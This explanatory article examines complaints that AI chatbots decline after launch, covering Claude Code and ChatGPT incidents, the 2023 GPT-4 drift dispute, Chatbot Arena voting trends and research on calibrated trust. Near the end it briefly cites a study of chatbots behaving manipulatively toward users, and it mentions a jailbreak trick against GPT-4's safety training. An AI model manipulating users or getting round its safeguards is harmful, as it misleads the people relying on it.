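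None of the three changes should have affected an up-to-date version of Claude Code between 10 and 15 April, but Fortune (2026) published an article about the complaints on 14 April. Axios followed on 16 April, the day Anthropic introduced the word limits. News of a decline can easily reach people after the faults are gone, and they may then blame the decline for an ordinary bad answer. In this case, quality also fell again within days, for a different reason.

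Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it could not easily distinguish the reports from the usual variation in feedback. Its tests had correctly shown that medium effort was a little worse, but the company mistakenly thought users would accept this in exchange for speed.

The memory bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and employees' own use of the product. It occurred only after an hour of idleness, so a test that ran without a break would never trigger it. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug hard to reproduce. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how Claude Code displayed thinking, which happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the version that customers had. Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause.

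The tests for the word limits were too narrow, and even a suitable test would have needed repeating. Reliably detecting a three-point change on Bjarnason and colleagues' coding test would take about four full runs of each version, by their method. Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of tests on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's hidden instructions. It also wants more of its employees to use the exact version the public uses.

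### Were any of the changes silent downgrades?

A silent downgrade must be deliberate and unannounced. Anthropic deliberately lowered the default effort, knowing that answers would be slightly worse, which is hard to reconcile with its statement that it never intentionally degrades its models. But it announced the change on screen and let users reverse it, so the downgrade wasn't silent.

Despite the announcement, Fortune reported accusations that Anthropic had not been candid about its changes to Claude. Anthropic says the dialog box explained its reasons, but does not say whether it warned that answers might get worse. Anthropic later added notices at startup, which suggests that many people had missed or misunderstood the first message.

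Users who suspected a deliberate cut were therefore partly right. Their theory that Anthropic was saving computing power is harder to assess. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, told users that the company had lowered the effort because people said Claude used too many tokens, while the postmortem emphasizes the long waits more. Both reasons could be true, and less thinking also saves Anthropic money. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* links such changes to an industry-wide shortage of computing power, but this does not show how much cost influenced Anthropic's decision.

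The memory bug was unintentional, and it fits poorly with a plan to save money because it made the servers repeat work. The change would have been more questionable if it had worked as intended. Anthropic planned to delete old reasoning once from each resumed session, partly to reduce costs, and it does not mention telling users. In any session where Claude still needed that reasoning, this would have been a small, unannounced downgrade.

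The word limits are harder to judge. Anthropic added them deliberately to reduce token use, and again does not mention announcing them. But it had looked for a loss of quality for several weeks and found none. It chose shorter answers without realising they would be worse, so this was an error of judgement.

All of this relies on Anthropic's account of its own product, but that account does explain why people who used Claude Code in different ways had different problems, and why forgetfulness appeared together with usage limits that ran out quickly. Outsiders could also have checked one of its claims at the time, that the same model should not have declined in quality when called through the API with a fixed effort level.

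### ChatGPT's thinking times

OpenAI made a quieter cut to thinking time in early 2026. Since September 2025, it had let paying ChatGPT users choose how long its reasoning model thought. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT just got a new ‘thinking’ control* explains that a setting called Standard became the default for everyone, and Plus subscribers who wanted their old default had to select an option called Extended.

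On 10 January 2026, OpenAI reduced the thinking time for GPT-5.2 Thinking on the Standard setting and a shorter one called Light, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The company said users preferred faster answers. It also accidentally reduced thinking time on the Extended setting. On 3 February, it made another small cut to Standard, and the next day it restored Extended to its earlier level.

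In these notes, OpenAI first mentioned the January reduction in thinking in an entry dated 4 February, 25 days after it happened. It had already published an entry on 22 January about new hidden instructions that made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational.

The January cut to Standard fits the definition of a silent downgrade better than anything in the Claude Code case, unless OpenAI announced it elsewhere. OpenAI made the cut deliberately, kept the same name, and describes such changes as balancing answer quality and speed. There is no evidence that it was trying to save money, but the definition does not require that. The notes do not give the size of the cut or its effect on quality, and many people with easy questions may have benefited from faster answers.

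The accidental cut to Extended was arguably more unfair than a silent downgrade would have been. People who selected Extended had asked for more thinking, and for 25 days they got less than before under the same label. They were also probably asking harder questions, for which thinking time matters most.

A label such as "Extended" works much like an alias, because the provider can change how much thinking it stands for. OpenAI also warns that thinking times are not directly comparable between models, so the same setting on a new model does not guarantee the same amount of thinking. Users can at least time the answers to a fixed set of questions. A consistent drop in response time is easier to detect than a small loss of quality, although faster servers could also cause it.

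### Later changes to GPT-5.6

The closest comparable case from the second half of 2026 followed OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 on 9 July. Some users complained that its highest reasoning setting quickly used up their allowance. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits it "didn't get everything quite right" with ChatGPT Work launch* reports that OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux agreed that the settings that used the most allowance had been too easy to select. The company changed the defaults and the model menu to steer people away from them.

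OpenAI had also briefly reduced the model's reasoning effort in a test, then restored it. Android Authority's *OpenAI is learning from Gemini's trouble with usage limits* (2026) reports that Sottiaux disclosed this while responding to concerns about excessive usage. The article does not say how many people were in the test, how long it lasted or whether they knew about it. If OpenAI did not tell them beforehand, this was a short silent downgrade. During such a test, two colleagues with the same subscription and settings can get different amounts of reasoning, with nothing in the product's menus to explain the difference.

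To reduce usage, OpenAI also cut the amount of text the model could handle at once from 372,000 tokens to 272,000. Someone with a short conversation would notice no difference, but a programmer with a 350,000-token session would have to do without about 78,000 tokens or rely on a summary. The model could then miss an early instruction even though its weights were the same.

Other savings need not affect the answers. Android Authority reports that OpenAI made GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version, more efficient to run and gave users 10% more usage as a result. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) describes improvements to the model, the serving system and the harness.

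OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card dated 6 August, reports that ChatGPT was getting a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol while Codex and ChatGPT Work kept the July version. Anyone who compared GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT and in Codex or ChatGPT Work was comparing different model versions as well as different harnesses.

Later that month, a Plus subscriber reported in *GPT-5.6 High execution regression* that ordinary chats had repeatedly stopped after 25 or 26 minutes, although one had previously run for 102. ChatGPT Work could still handle long tasks. Random sampling is unlikely to make a model stop at almost the same minute each time, so a time limit or a fault in the product is more likely, but one user's account does not establish which. Another user wrote in *Why is GPT-5.6 failing long-context tasks?* that OpenAI had acknowledged and fixed a fault that sent about 3% of Pro and Thinking turns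 to GPT-5.5-mini, so an accidental model swap could also realistically explain some bad answers that month.

On 26 October, OpenAI gave clearer notice of a change, telling Plus and Pro subscribers in its *ChatGPT release notes* that one of the default presets in ChatGPT Work might now use GPT-6.1 Terra at medium effort instead of GPT-6.1 Sol at light effort. This changed both the model and the amount of thinking, so it could have improved results on some tasks and worsened them on others. A subscriber who noticed a difference could look up what had changed and select the old combination by hand.

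## The belief that models decline after launch

Many people say that a chatbot was brilliant in its first weeks and has got worse since. The system may have changed, or the tasks people give it, or the person judging its answers.

Suppose a paralegal who asks a chatbot to list termination clauses every Monday finds the lists worse in September than in March. If the system has changed, the chatbot will now also do worse on the March contracts, on average over many attempts. If the September contracts are just longer or more complicated, it will do as well as before on the March ones. If only the paralegal's judgment has changed, a list saved in March will now disappoint too, because the paralegal will see gaps that went unnoticed at the time. Few people save old answers, so most compare new answers with what they remember of the old ones.

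### The 2023 dispute over GPT-4

By July 2023, many AI enthusiasts were convinced that GPT-4 had got worse since its release in March. A widely viewed post claimed that OpenAI had lowered its performance to save money, which OpenAI denied. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) then compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 and its cheaper predecessor, GPT-3.5. In the most striking test, which was to judge whether each of 500 numbers was prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%.

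All 500 numbers were prime, so the right answer was always yes. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) pointed this out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* and tested the same snapshots on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime", and the June one almost always guessed "composite". GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite direction. Even when a model listed all the divisors it needed to check, it usually gave an answer without checking them.

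A model that guesses "prime" with probability $p$, whatever the number, is right on a share $p$ of primes and $1-p$ of composites. On a test with equal numbers of each, its expected accuracy is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}p+\tfrac{1}{2}(1-p)=\tfrac{1}{2}$$

If a model answers "prime" with the same probability $p$ for every number, a fall in $p$ from 0.976 to 0.024 makes it seem much worse on a test made up of primes and much better on a test made up of composites. On a test with equal numbers of each, it scores 50% both times.

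The researchers later revised their paper and added composite numbers to the test. On the mixed set, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% in March to 51% in June, a much smaller drop than in the original test. But the new figures also count against Narayanan and Kapoor's verdict that all the snapshots were "equally awful", because if the March version still got 97.6% of the primes right, it must have got about 70% of the composites right.

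The choice of composites probably explains the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with a factor below 30 so that a model could not use shortcuts such as checking the last digit. About 95% of the composites between 1,000 and 20,000 have such a factor, so a random sample would consist mostly of easy cases. The March version could apparently classify many of these correctly, but the June version, asked in the same way, did no better than chance.

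The June version had also stopped writing out its reasoning. Chen, Zaharia and Zou had told the models to reason step by step, and the March GPT-4 wrote an average of 821 characters per answer. The June version wrote fewer than four, typically just "No". Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced this result and consider it a change in behaviour rather than a loss of capability. A capability is what a model can do given a suitable prompt, while its behaviour is what it does in response to a particular prompt.

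Narayanan and Kapoor argue that models acquire their capabilities during pre-training, the long and expensive first stage of training, which companies do not repeat for a finished model. Fine-tuning, a cheaper stage that companies repeat regularly, strongly affects behaviour and can bring out or suppress a capability. A model that fails with one prompt may therefore succeed with another, and the prime-number test used only one wording. But, as they acknowledge, the distinction between capability and behaviour is little help to someone who doesn't know the new prompt.

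The coding test shows that a change in behaviour can affect some users much more than others. In March, 52% of GPT-4's answers to 50 easy programming problems ran as submitted, but in June only 10% did. The June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, which made an automatic checker reject it. A programmer who copied the code by hand could ignore the marks, but a company whose software ran the answers directly might find that its product had stopped working. In their revised paper, Chen, Zaharia and Zou removed the text that was not code and submitted the answers again. The June version's success rate rose to about 70%, so the drop came from the added text, not worse code.

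On the other two tasks, GPT-4 solved slightly more visual puzzles in June and directly answered 5% of 100 sensitive questions, down from 21%. A well-known trick for getting around its safety training also worked less often. Whether that is a decline depends on what a person wants from the model. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou said it was very difficult to tell whether either model was getting better or worse in general.

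People who noticed a change in GPT-4 that summer may well have been right, especially if they used an alias that had moved to the June version. The paper was not evidence that OpenAI had cut quality to save money, and Zaharia confirmed the researchers weren't suggesting it had.

Willison (2023), in *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren't convinced*, thought it more likely that people were noticing more of GPT-4's flaws because the novelty had worn off than that the model had declined. Willison also complained that OpenAI did not publish release notes, without which users could hardly tell whether the model or their opinion of it had changed. The comparison of snapshots could not test the novelty explanation because it measured only the models, not how people judged them.

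### Harder work for the same tool

People seem likely to give a chatbot harder tasks as they get used to it. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) looked for this in conversations that about 12,000 people had with Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024, starting from each person's first recorded use. They also took a daily sample of conversations from all new users in those months.

The work did get harder across all users. Simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% of conversations to 49.2%, while requests to write something rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. Individual users' messages became 6–10% more complex over time, as measured by sentence length, which was about a third of the change for the whole group. New users who differed from earlier ones caused most of the group's shift.

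A service can therefore receive harder requests and fail more often overall, even though most of its users are doing what they always did. Harder tasks explain one person's sense of decline less well. But Hicke and Tomlinson measured tasks by broad category, so they could have missed someone who moved from small programs to large ones. Their data also cover a general-purpose chatbot, while many of the loudest complaints come from programmers.

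In October 2025, OpenAI investigated weeks of complaints that Codex had become worse around the launch of a new model, GPT-5-Codex, on 15 September. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex, reported the findings in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025). A team spent a week proposing causes and testing them one at a time. It found no single large fault that would explain a steady decline.

One cause lay partly in how people used Codex. When a conversation nearly fills the space a model can handle, Codex has the model summarise it and continue from the summary, which is called compaction. OpenAI confirmed in tests that performance falls as the number of compactions in a session rises, and a growing share of sessions used compaction. Users had also connected Codex to more outside tools, and simpler setups did better in OpenAI's tests. A programmer with longer conversations and more tools could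 therefore get worse results from an unchanged model.

The system also had real faults. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and OpenAI stopped using it. A bug in how Codex restricted token choice sometimes made the model switch languages mid-answer, but it affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. OpenAI also tested two months of changes to Codex's instructions and found no decline from them. OpenAI was reporting on its own product, but it blamed both the users and the system.

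### A million blind votes

To find out whether the judges change, researchers need people to judge the same models for a long time without knowing which models they are. Chatbot Arena, a public website, happened to collect such judgments. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better answer, a tie, or "both are bad." The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

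In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed the site's public log from May 2023 to 14 August 2024. They kept only votes between two models with fixed versions, either dated snapshots or models with published weights, and excluded aliases. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of models. Their main analysis gives each pair its own baseline and counts only changes in the votes on that pair, so the arrival of weaker models on the site cannot create a trend.

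They describe a vote with a simple model. The voter sees answers with perceived quality $q_a$ and $q_b$, and has a threshold $r$ that an answer must reach to be acceptable. The voter rejects both answers if

$$\max(q_a,q_b)<r$$

and otherwise prefers the better one. If two answers are worth 6 and 4 out of 10, a voter with a threshold of 5 chooses the first. A voter with a threshold of 7 rejects both, although the first answer is still the better of the two.

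The votes changed in just this way. The table gives the average change within the same pair, in percentage points a month:

| Outcome | May 2023–August 2024 | January–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are bad | +1.71 | +1.91 |
| One answer is better | −1.62 | −1.96 |
| Tie | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner | +0.13 | 0.00 |

Over the whole period, voters called both answers bad 17.1% of the time, so a rise of 1.71 points a month is large. Its standard error is 0.18 points, which makes chance a very unlikely explanation. A simpler comparison also shows a rise, using the fourteen pairs that drew at least 50 votes each between May and October 2023 and again between February and August 2024. Voters rejected both answers more often in the later period for all fourteen pairs, and the average share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

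The pace is less certain than the direction. The year 2024 accounts for 92% of these votes, and a typical vote concerned a pair that the site compared for only about two months, so the long trend combines many short, overlapping ones. Among the few pairs that lasted at least six months, the rise was 1.10 points a month.

The ranking of the models stayed much steadier. In 2024, voters who picked a winner chose the stronger model about two-thirds of the time, with no trend. This share would have drifted towards one half if voters had become careless, and would have fallen if the stronger model in each pair had declined while the other had not. It did fall during 2023, by as much as 9.4 points, but the site then had few votes on a small set of early models.

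A steady ranking cannot show that the judges were responsible, however. Suppose that both answers seem worse by the same amount $d$. Then

$$\max(q_a-d,\,q_b-d)<r \quad\text{is the same condition as}\quad \max(q_a,q_b)<r+d$$

If both answers got worse, the votes would be the same as if judges had raised their threshold, and the better answer would still be ahead. Both answers could get worse because the questions became harder or because the website changed how it ran all its models. The case that judges became pickier therefore depends on ruling out these explanations.

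### Ruling out the questions, the models and the website

Chen, Zheng and Zhu repeated the analysis under many conditions, including these:

| Condition | Monthly rise in "both are bad" |
|---|---|
| Adjusted for the language, subject, difficulty and length of the request, and whether the conversation continued | 1.57 points |
| Only easy, single-question requests in English | 1.30 |
| Only dated snapshots from OpenAI and Anthropic | 1.41 |
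| Only models with published weights | 2.12 |
| Only models whose answers stayed about the same length | 1.16 |
| Only changes between one edit of the voting page and the next | 1.03 |

Harder questions are the most serious rival explanation for the rise. The log contains no text, so the researchers used difficulty labels that a language model had assigned to every request by the same written criteria. Adjusting for these labels and other features of the conversation removes only about 8% of the rise. But the labels and features together explain only about 2% of the variation in votes on the same pair, so much of the rest could come from differences that the labels miss. The researchers calculate that unrecorded differences could account for the whole rise only if they explained far more of the votes than the recorded ones do. The ideal test would compare identical requests. On requests that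 recurred often, the rise was 1.61 points, but there were too few votes to rule out zero.

The company that runs a fixed version of a model can still change its hidden instructions or limit the length of its answers. Such changes would often alter how much the model writes, so the researchers checked the models whose answer lengths stayed stable. The rise was smaller for those models, which may mean that such changes contributed to the rise, or only that these models were on the site at different times.

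Of the 18 models with the most votes, 17 received significantly more "both are bad" votes as time passed. These models came from several developers, so one provider quietly degrading its models could not explain the overall pattern. For each model, the researchers used votes that did not involve it to estimate how voters' harshness changed each month, then subtracted that change from the model's own votes. This reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19, so most of the change was common to all the models.

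All the models shared a website, and its developers edited the voting page 56 times during the study. A new layout could make people vote differently. But the rise continued between edits, and the jumps after the eleven largest edits were, on average, no bigger than those on randomly chosen dates. The rise remains in every check, though some put it at not much more than half the main figure of 1.71 points a month, so judges may have become pickier more slowly than that figure suggests.

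### Regular voters and newcomers

To test whether harsh newcomers had replaced generous early enthusiasts, Chen, Zheng and Zhu followed 24,508 voters who used the site over at least a month. These voters became harsher by 1.90 points a month. A much smaller group judged the same pair of models more than a month apart, and their "both are bad" votes on that pair rose by 2.30 points a month.

Voters who arrived later were also harsher on their first recorded vote. Their chance of rejecting both answers rose by 1.25 percentage points with each month of arrival. Many had presumably used ChatGPT or another chatbot elsewhere and brought expectations from it.

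The log identifies voters by network address, which weakens both results. Many people in an office may share one address, so a voter who seems to have become harsher could be a different person. A regular voter who gets a new address counts as a newcomer. Experienced voters tend to be harsher, and more of them will have changed address as time passes, so counting them as newcomers could make each new group look harsher than it was.

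Voters were no harsher in their next vote after encountering one excellent model. If better AI did raise their standards, it did so gradually. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the models on the site improved so much that an average late one would be expected to score about 78% against an average early one. Yet voters rejected both answers about as often, with "both are bad" going from 19.4% to 20.6% of all votes on the site.

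The researchers suggest that progress across the industry raises the standard for every model. Their data fit this explanation but cannot prove it, because the models improved at a nearly steady rate over the months studied. Anything else that grew steadily over those months, such as press coverage of AI mistakes, would fit as well. The votes also don't show whether users raised their standards or began checking answers more closely. Someone who has learned to check citations will reject an answer with a false one, even if their standards haven't changed.

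This distinction matters to anyone who responds to a complaint. Some users complain because their standards have risen and an answer that used to be good enough now disappoints them. Others have started to look more closely and noticed a mistake that was always there, so they are now better judges of the system.

The paper's title, which says AI isn't getting dumber, is a broader claim than its data support. Chen, Zheng and Zhu deliberately left out aliases and consumer products, where most of the confirmed changes have happened. They showed that complaints can grow when a model stays the same, but they did not test whether any particular service stayed the same. Arena's voters are also people who enjoy comparing chatbots, and nobody knows whether their standards have kept rising since August 2024.

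### Complaints after two launches in 2026

OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, and within weeks users were complaining that it had declined. On 15 May, the company posted an entry titled *GPT5.5 Performance Degradation* on its status page, saying it was investigating reports that the model was performing worse for some users. According to Pingoru (2026), a site that tracks outages, OpenAI applied a fix about eight hours later and declared a full recovery on 17 May.

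*GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*, by Editor J, quotes Sottiaux's statement that the Codex team had fixed two issues that "could explain this degradation" over roughly the previous 48 hours. OpenAI did not publish details of the issues or say how many people they affected. The fault the company confirmed in Codex lasted about two days, so it cannot explain complaints from the beginning of May. Those complaints may have had another cause, or no cause in the system at all.

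People continued to complain after the fix. In *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a programmer wrote that medium effort used to be enough for work on an app's screens, but now even the highest setting made careless mistakes. The programmer admitted that this was subjective. After someone replied to announce a recent fix, the programmer at first could not tell whether it had helped, and later decided it had not.

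The programmer then gave the work to Claude Opus 4.8, a rival model that had just come out. Opus criticised GPT-5.5's code and quickly solved the outstanding problems, which the programmer took as confirmation that GPT-5.5 had declined. The result is good evidence that Opus was better at that job, but it doesn't show a decline, because even an unchanged GPT-5.5 would look worse beside a stronger model. The programmer could have learned more by giving GPT-5.5 several attempts at a task it had completed easily in April.

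Another user in the same thread reported that GPT-5.5 had recovered for a while, then got worse again on a day with repeated overload messages. This user suspected routing or a capacity shortage but said the cause was unknown. OpenAI's entry for 15–17 May doesn't resolve this, because it covers neither the later complaints nor any link between quality and load.

The next cycle was faster. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, at first to a limited set of organisations (Willison, 2026, *GPT‑6 Astra*). The Chinese financial news service 新浪财经 (2026) reported, from Sottiaux's announcement, that by 12 September in China the Codex team had found and fixed several defects after complaints about Astra's quality.

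Users were still complaining three days later. *OpenAI着手修复GPT-6 Astra降智问题* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 快科技, said that praise for Astra had turned into complaints within days, and that something similar happens after every major release. It reported that OpenAI had issued a new version of the ChatGPT and Codex app, which some users said had helped but not solved the problem.

快科技 also repeated claims that Chinese-language users had suffered most and that OpenAI had routed many of them to weaker models. It offered no logs or measurements, and it blamed a shortage of computing power without showing that a shortage had affected the answers. Some of these users may have bought access from unofficial resellers, which often fail checks of which model they serve, so even if users did get weaker models, OpenAI was not necessarily responsible.

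The article recommended a web page that tries to identify a model from its supposedly random numbers, much as Zhang and colleagues' IRIS does. Its results could be useful, but the article gives no false-alarm rate. Thousands of suspicious people may run the test, and those who get an alarming result are the most likely to post it. If even 2% of tests on honest services gave a false alarm, 10,000 such tests would produce 200 convincing screenshots although no model had been swapped.

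Rising standards would lead users to complain about a new model even if nothing went wrong, but they don't explain a sudden collapse well. At the pace Chen, Zheng and Zhu measured, voters would become only about half a percentage point more likely over nine days to reject both answers. Fading novelty could work faster, since people who buy a much-praised new model know what they are using and expect a great deal, whereas Arena's voters do not know which model they are judging. An unlucky run of answers or a fault could also disappoint someone overnight, and OpenAI found faults after both launches.

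Finding a defect does not show that it caused most of the complaints. In 2025, the Codex team searched for a week and found several defects, but none was large enough to explain the decline users described. OpenAI confirmed problems affecting GPT-5.5 and Astra, but without figures for how many answers they spoiled, nobody outside the company can tell how many of the complaints they explain in either case.

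## How these beliefs distort trust

People who use a chatbot for work have to decide which of its answers to accept and which to check. Someone who believes that quality falls at busy hours, or that the company has swapped in a weaker model, expects more mistakes at some times than at others. If the belief is wrong, that person will focus their checking on answers that are no more likely to contain mistakes than the rest.

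### Calibrated trust

Trust is calibrated when reliance matches how often the system is right on the task at hand. The idea comes from research on machines such as autopilots and factory controllers. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, because an operator can trust a machine and still not use it, such as when there is no time to switch it on. Too much trust leads to misuse, as when the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in after the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Too little trust leads to disuse, as when paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

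People can trust a chatbot the right amount overall and still trust the wrong answers. Suppose a chatbot gets 80 of 100 questions right, and two people each accept 80 of its answers. One accepts exactly the 80 right ones. The other chooses at random, on average accepting 64 right answers and 16 wrong ones, and rejecting 16 right ones.

Lee and See use "functional specificity" for trust that differs between a system's functions, and "temporal specificity" for trust that follows changes in its capability over time. A user who accepts a chatbot's summaries but checks its arithmetic shows functional specificity. One who avoids it on weekday afternoons is aiming for temporal specificity, which helps only if quality changes with the hour. There is little evidence that it does, but the *AgentLens* tests showed that success rates differ greatly between tasks. Much of the harm from false beliefs about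 quality comes from users attributing differences between tasks to the time of day.

### Blaming the day for a weak task

Suppose the paralegal's chatbot finds every termination clause in 95% of ordinary contracts, but in only 50% of contracts that put some clauses in an annex. One Monday, a contract with an annex produces an incomplete list. The paralegal decides that the chatbot is having a bad day and tries again on Tuesday. Even if nothing has changed, the new list has a 50% chance of being complete, which would seem to confirm the theory. The paralegal never learns to check annexes and, on supposedly good days, will accept the lists for these contracts even though half of them are incomplete.

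When a chatbot gives two conflicting answers to a question with only one right answer, at least one is wrong. This is good evidence that the chatbot is unreliable on that question and a reason to check the answer elsewhere, but much weaker evidence that the service has changed.

Some people react to inconsistency in an AI's answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) watched 16 people answer factual and maths questions with ChatGPT. One participant trusted it less because it answered simple questions inconsistently. Another noticed that it had dated Tesla's first car to 2008 and then to 2006, questioned it for three more rounds, and reached the right answer.

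*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured this reaction in 604 people. Each answered eight obscure factual questions with the help of a fictional AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half of both the right and the wrong answers contradicted themselves. Participants went along with 85% of the consistent answers and 62% of the inconsistent ones, but whether an answer was right made no reliable difference. They were using consistency as a substitute for knowledge they lacked, which didn't help in this experiment because the consistent answers were wrong as often as the inconsistent ones. Each contradiction was within a single answer, so the result does not show how people react when an AI's answer changes from one day to the next.

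People also use an AI's performance on one task to judge how well it will do on another. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024), participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and then estimated again. The researchers collected 18,972 of these responses across 79 kinds of task. Most random pairs of questions changed nobody's estimate, so the researchers increasingly chose pairs that seemed likely to.

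MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* (2024) reports that participants were good at predicting from one answer how a person would do on a related question, but much worse at predicting how a language model would. The researchers also trained a small language model to predict when people would revise their estimates. On average, it predicted a 46% chance of a revision after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one.

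The models of the time had uneven skills. Llama-2 70B, for instance, solved a puzzle about football players swapping positions, then failed a nearly identical one. In a person, such a failure would suggest tiredness or distraction. A user who expects a model's skills to be like a person's could easily conclude that something has happened to the model. This is an inference, since the study included no questions about changes over time.

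Vafa and colleagues also show how wrong expectations can make a better model less useful. The success rate that a user gets from model $f$ is

$$\sum_x h(x\mid f)\,t(x,f(x))$$

where $h(x\mid f)$ is the share of the user's questions that are question $x$, given what the user believes about the model, and $t$ is 1 if the model answers it correctly and 0 if not. Suppose that one model can do only arithmetic, and its user gives it only arithmetic. It succeeds every time. A better model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. If its user assumes it can do all mathematics and gives it equal amounts of the three, it succeeds only two-thirds of the time.

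In a simulation of users deciding whether to rely on a model, GPT-4 did best of eight models when users needed to be only 50% confident and worst when they needed to be 99% confident, though all eight were almost level at 99%. The users were simulated from a small language model's predictions, so this part of the study did not observe anyone making a high-stakes decision.

A person's theory also affects whom they blame. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of manipulative behaviour by chatbots, found that users' explanations influenced whether they blamed the chatbot, its designers or themselves. If the real problem is annexes, it won't help much for the paralegal to blame the company and complain or wait for a fix, or to blame the prompt and rewrite it.

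### Checking less at the "good" hours

Suppose a chatbot is right 80% of the time all day, but a user believes it is better in the morning. The user checks every afternoon answer and no morning ones, so 20 errors in every 100 morning answers go unnoticed. The afternoon checks also find 20 errors per 100, which will seem to confirm the belief because the user hasn't seen any morning errors.

The habit also wastes checking time. Suppose the user gets 200 answers, half in the morning and half in the afternoon, and has time to check 100. Half the questions are easy, with 95% of answers right, and half are hard, with 65% right. Both kinds are spread evenly over the day. Checking the afternoon answers finds 20 of the 40 errors, while checking the answers to hard questions finds 35.

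The experiments described here did not test whether people check less at hours they consider good. But they do show how badly people judge an AI when they never learn whether it was right. In Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, participants answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an AI adviser, which tried to persuade them of a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation and others did not. The table gives the share who adopted the adviser's fifth answer:

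| Participants | Adviser had always been right | Adviser had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure of their own answer, told the correct answers | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure of their own answer, not told | 90% | 89% |
| Confident and right, told the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Confident and right, not told | 38% | 48% |

Participants who never learned the correct answers trusted an adviser that had been wrong four times about as much as one that had been right four times. The difference between 38% and 48% could be due to chance. Most people trusted the adviser from the start and lost trust only when they saw that it had been wrong. The advisers were told to persuade and allowed to lie, and most participants were psychology students, so the percentages would probably differ in ordinary use. But a user who doesn't check any of the AI's answers in the morning is in a similar position to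 the participants who never learned the correct ones.

People also can't count on noticing mistakes as they read. In Kim and colleagues' sessions, ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 tasks, and participants ended up agreeing with it in 9 of them. In their larger experiment, with 308 people, explanations made participants more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, while links to sources made them less likely to accept wrong ones. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people who missed a flaw in a model's reasoning trusted it almost as much as when there was no flaw. Omissions were the flaws most likely to go unnoticed. Participants missed the flaw and relied heavily on the model in 27.5% of those cases, compared with 14.5% of cases where the reasoning contradicted itself.

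A belief that AI has bad hours could also make the feedback people do get less useful. Participants in Jones and colleagues' study who learned that the adviser had been wrong trusted it less the next time. But someone who attributes every known error to the afternoon has no reason to trust the morning answers less. This seems likely, though it is also an inference.

In a survey reported in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of participants said that encountering made-up answers had not changed their trust, 20% reported a small loss of trust and 31% a large one. Those whose trust did not change may have been mistaken, or they may have already allowed for such errors. Many participants also said they trusted a chatbot less when more was at stake. It makes sense to check those answers more carefully, although higher stakes do not by themselves make an answer more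 likely to be wrong.

A belief can also change without much effect on behaviour. Chen, Kim and colleagues showed most participants a video under five minutes long before the questions with Theta. It presented language models as either machines, tools or companions. Those who saw the companion video credited the models with more mental abilities, such as having intentions. But participants in all the groups, including one that saw no video, agreed with Theta about equally often, between 74% and 77% of the time. The only difference was that people who saw the machine video accepted fewer of the inconsistent answers (57%). Some people who complain about bad afternoons may therefore check the AI's answers no differently from anyone else.

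### What one bad day is worth

A bad day should make a user a little more suspicious. Suppose that before the week begins, there is a 5% chance that the service will be degraded. A bad day happens 30% of the time if the service is degraded and 15% of the time if it is not. After one bad day, the chance that the service is degraded is

$$\frac{0.05\times0.30}{0.05\times0.30+0.95\times0.15}\approx 9.5\%$$

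The chance that the service is degraded has almost doubled, but the odds are still more than nine to one against it. The terrible day in the earlier example was stronger evidence because a fall in quality made it four and a half times as likely, rather than twice.

Independent repeated tests would add much more. Suppose the user runs several small tests in new chats, and each has the same 30% or 15% chance of a bad result:

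| Test results | Chance that the service is degraded |
|---|---|
| One test, good | 4.2% |
| One test, bad | 9.5% |
| Three tests, all bad | 30% |
| Five tests, all bad | 63% |
| Ten tests, three bad | 9.8% |
| Ten tests, five bad | 39% |

The good results matter as much as the bad ones. A degraded service would average three bad results in ten, but a healthy service would produce three in ten about half as often as the degraded one does. The user therefore learns hardly more from all ten results than from a single bad one.

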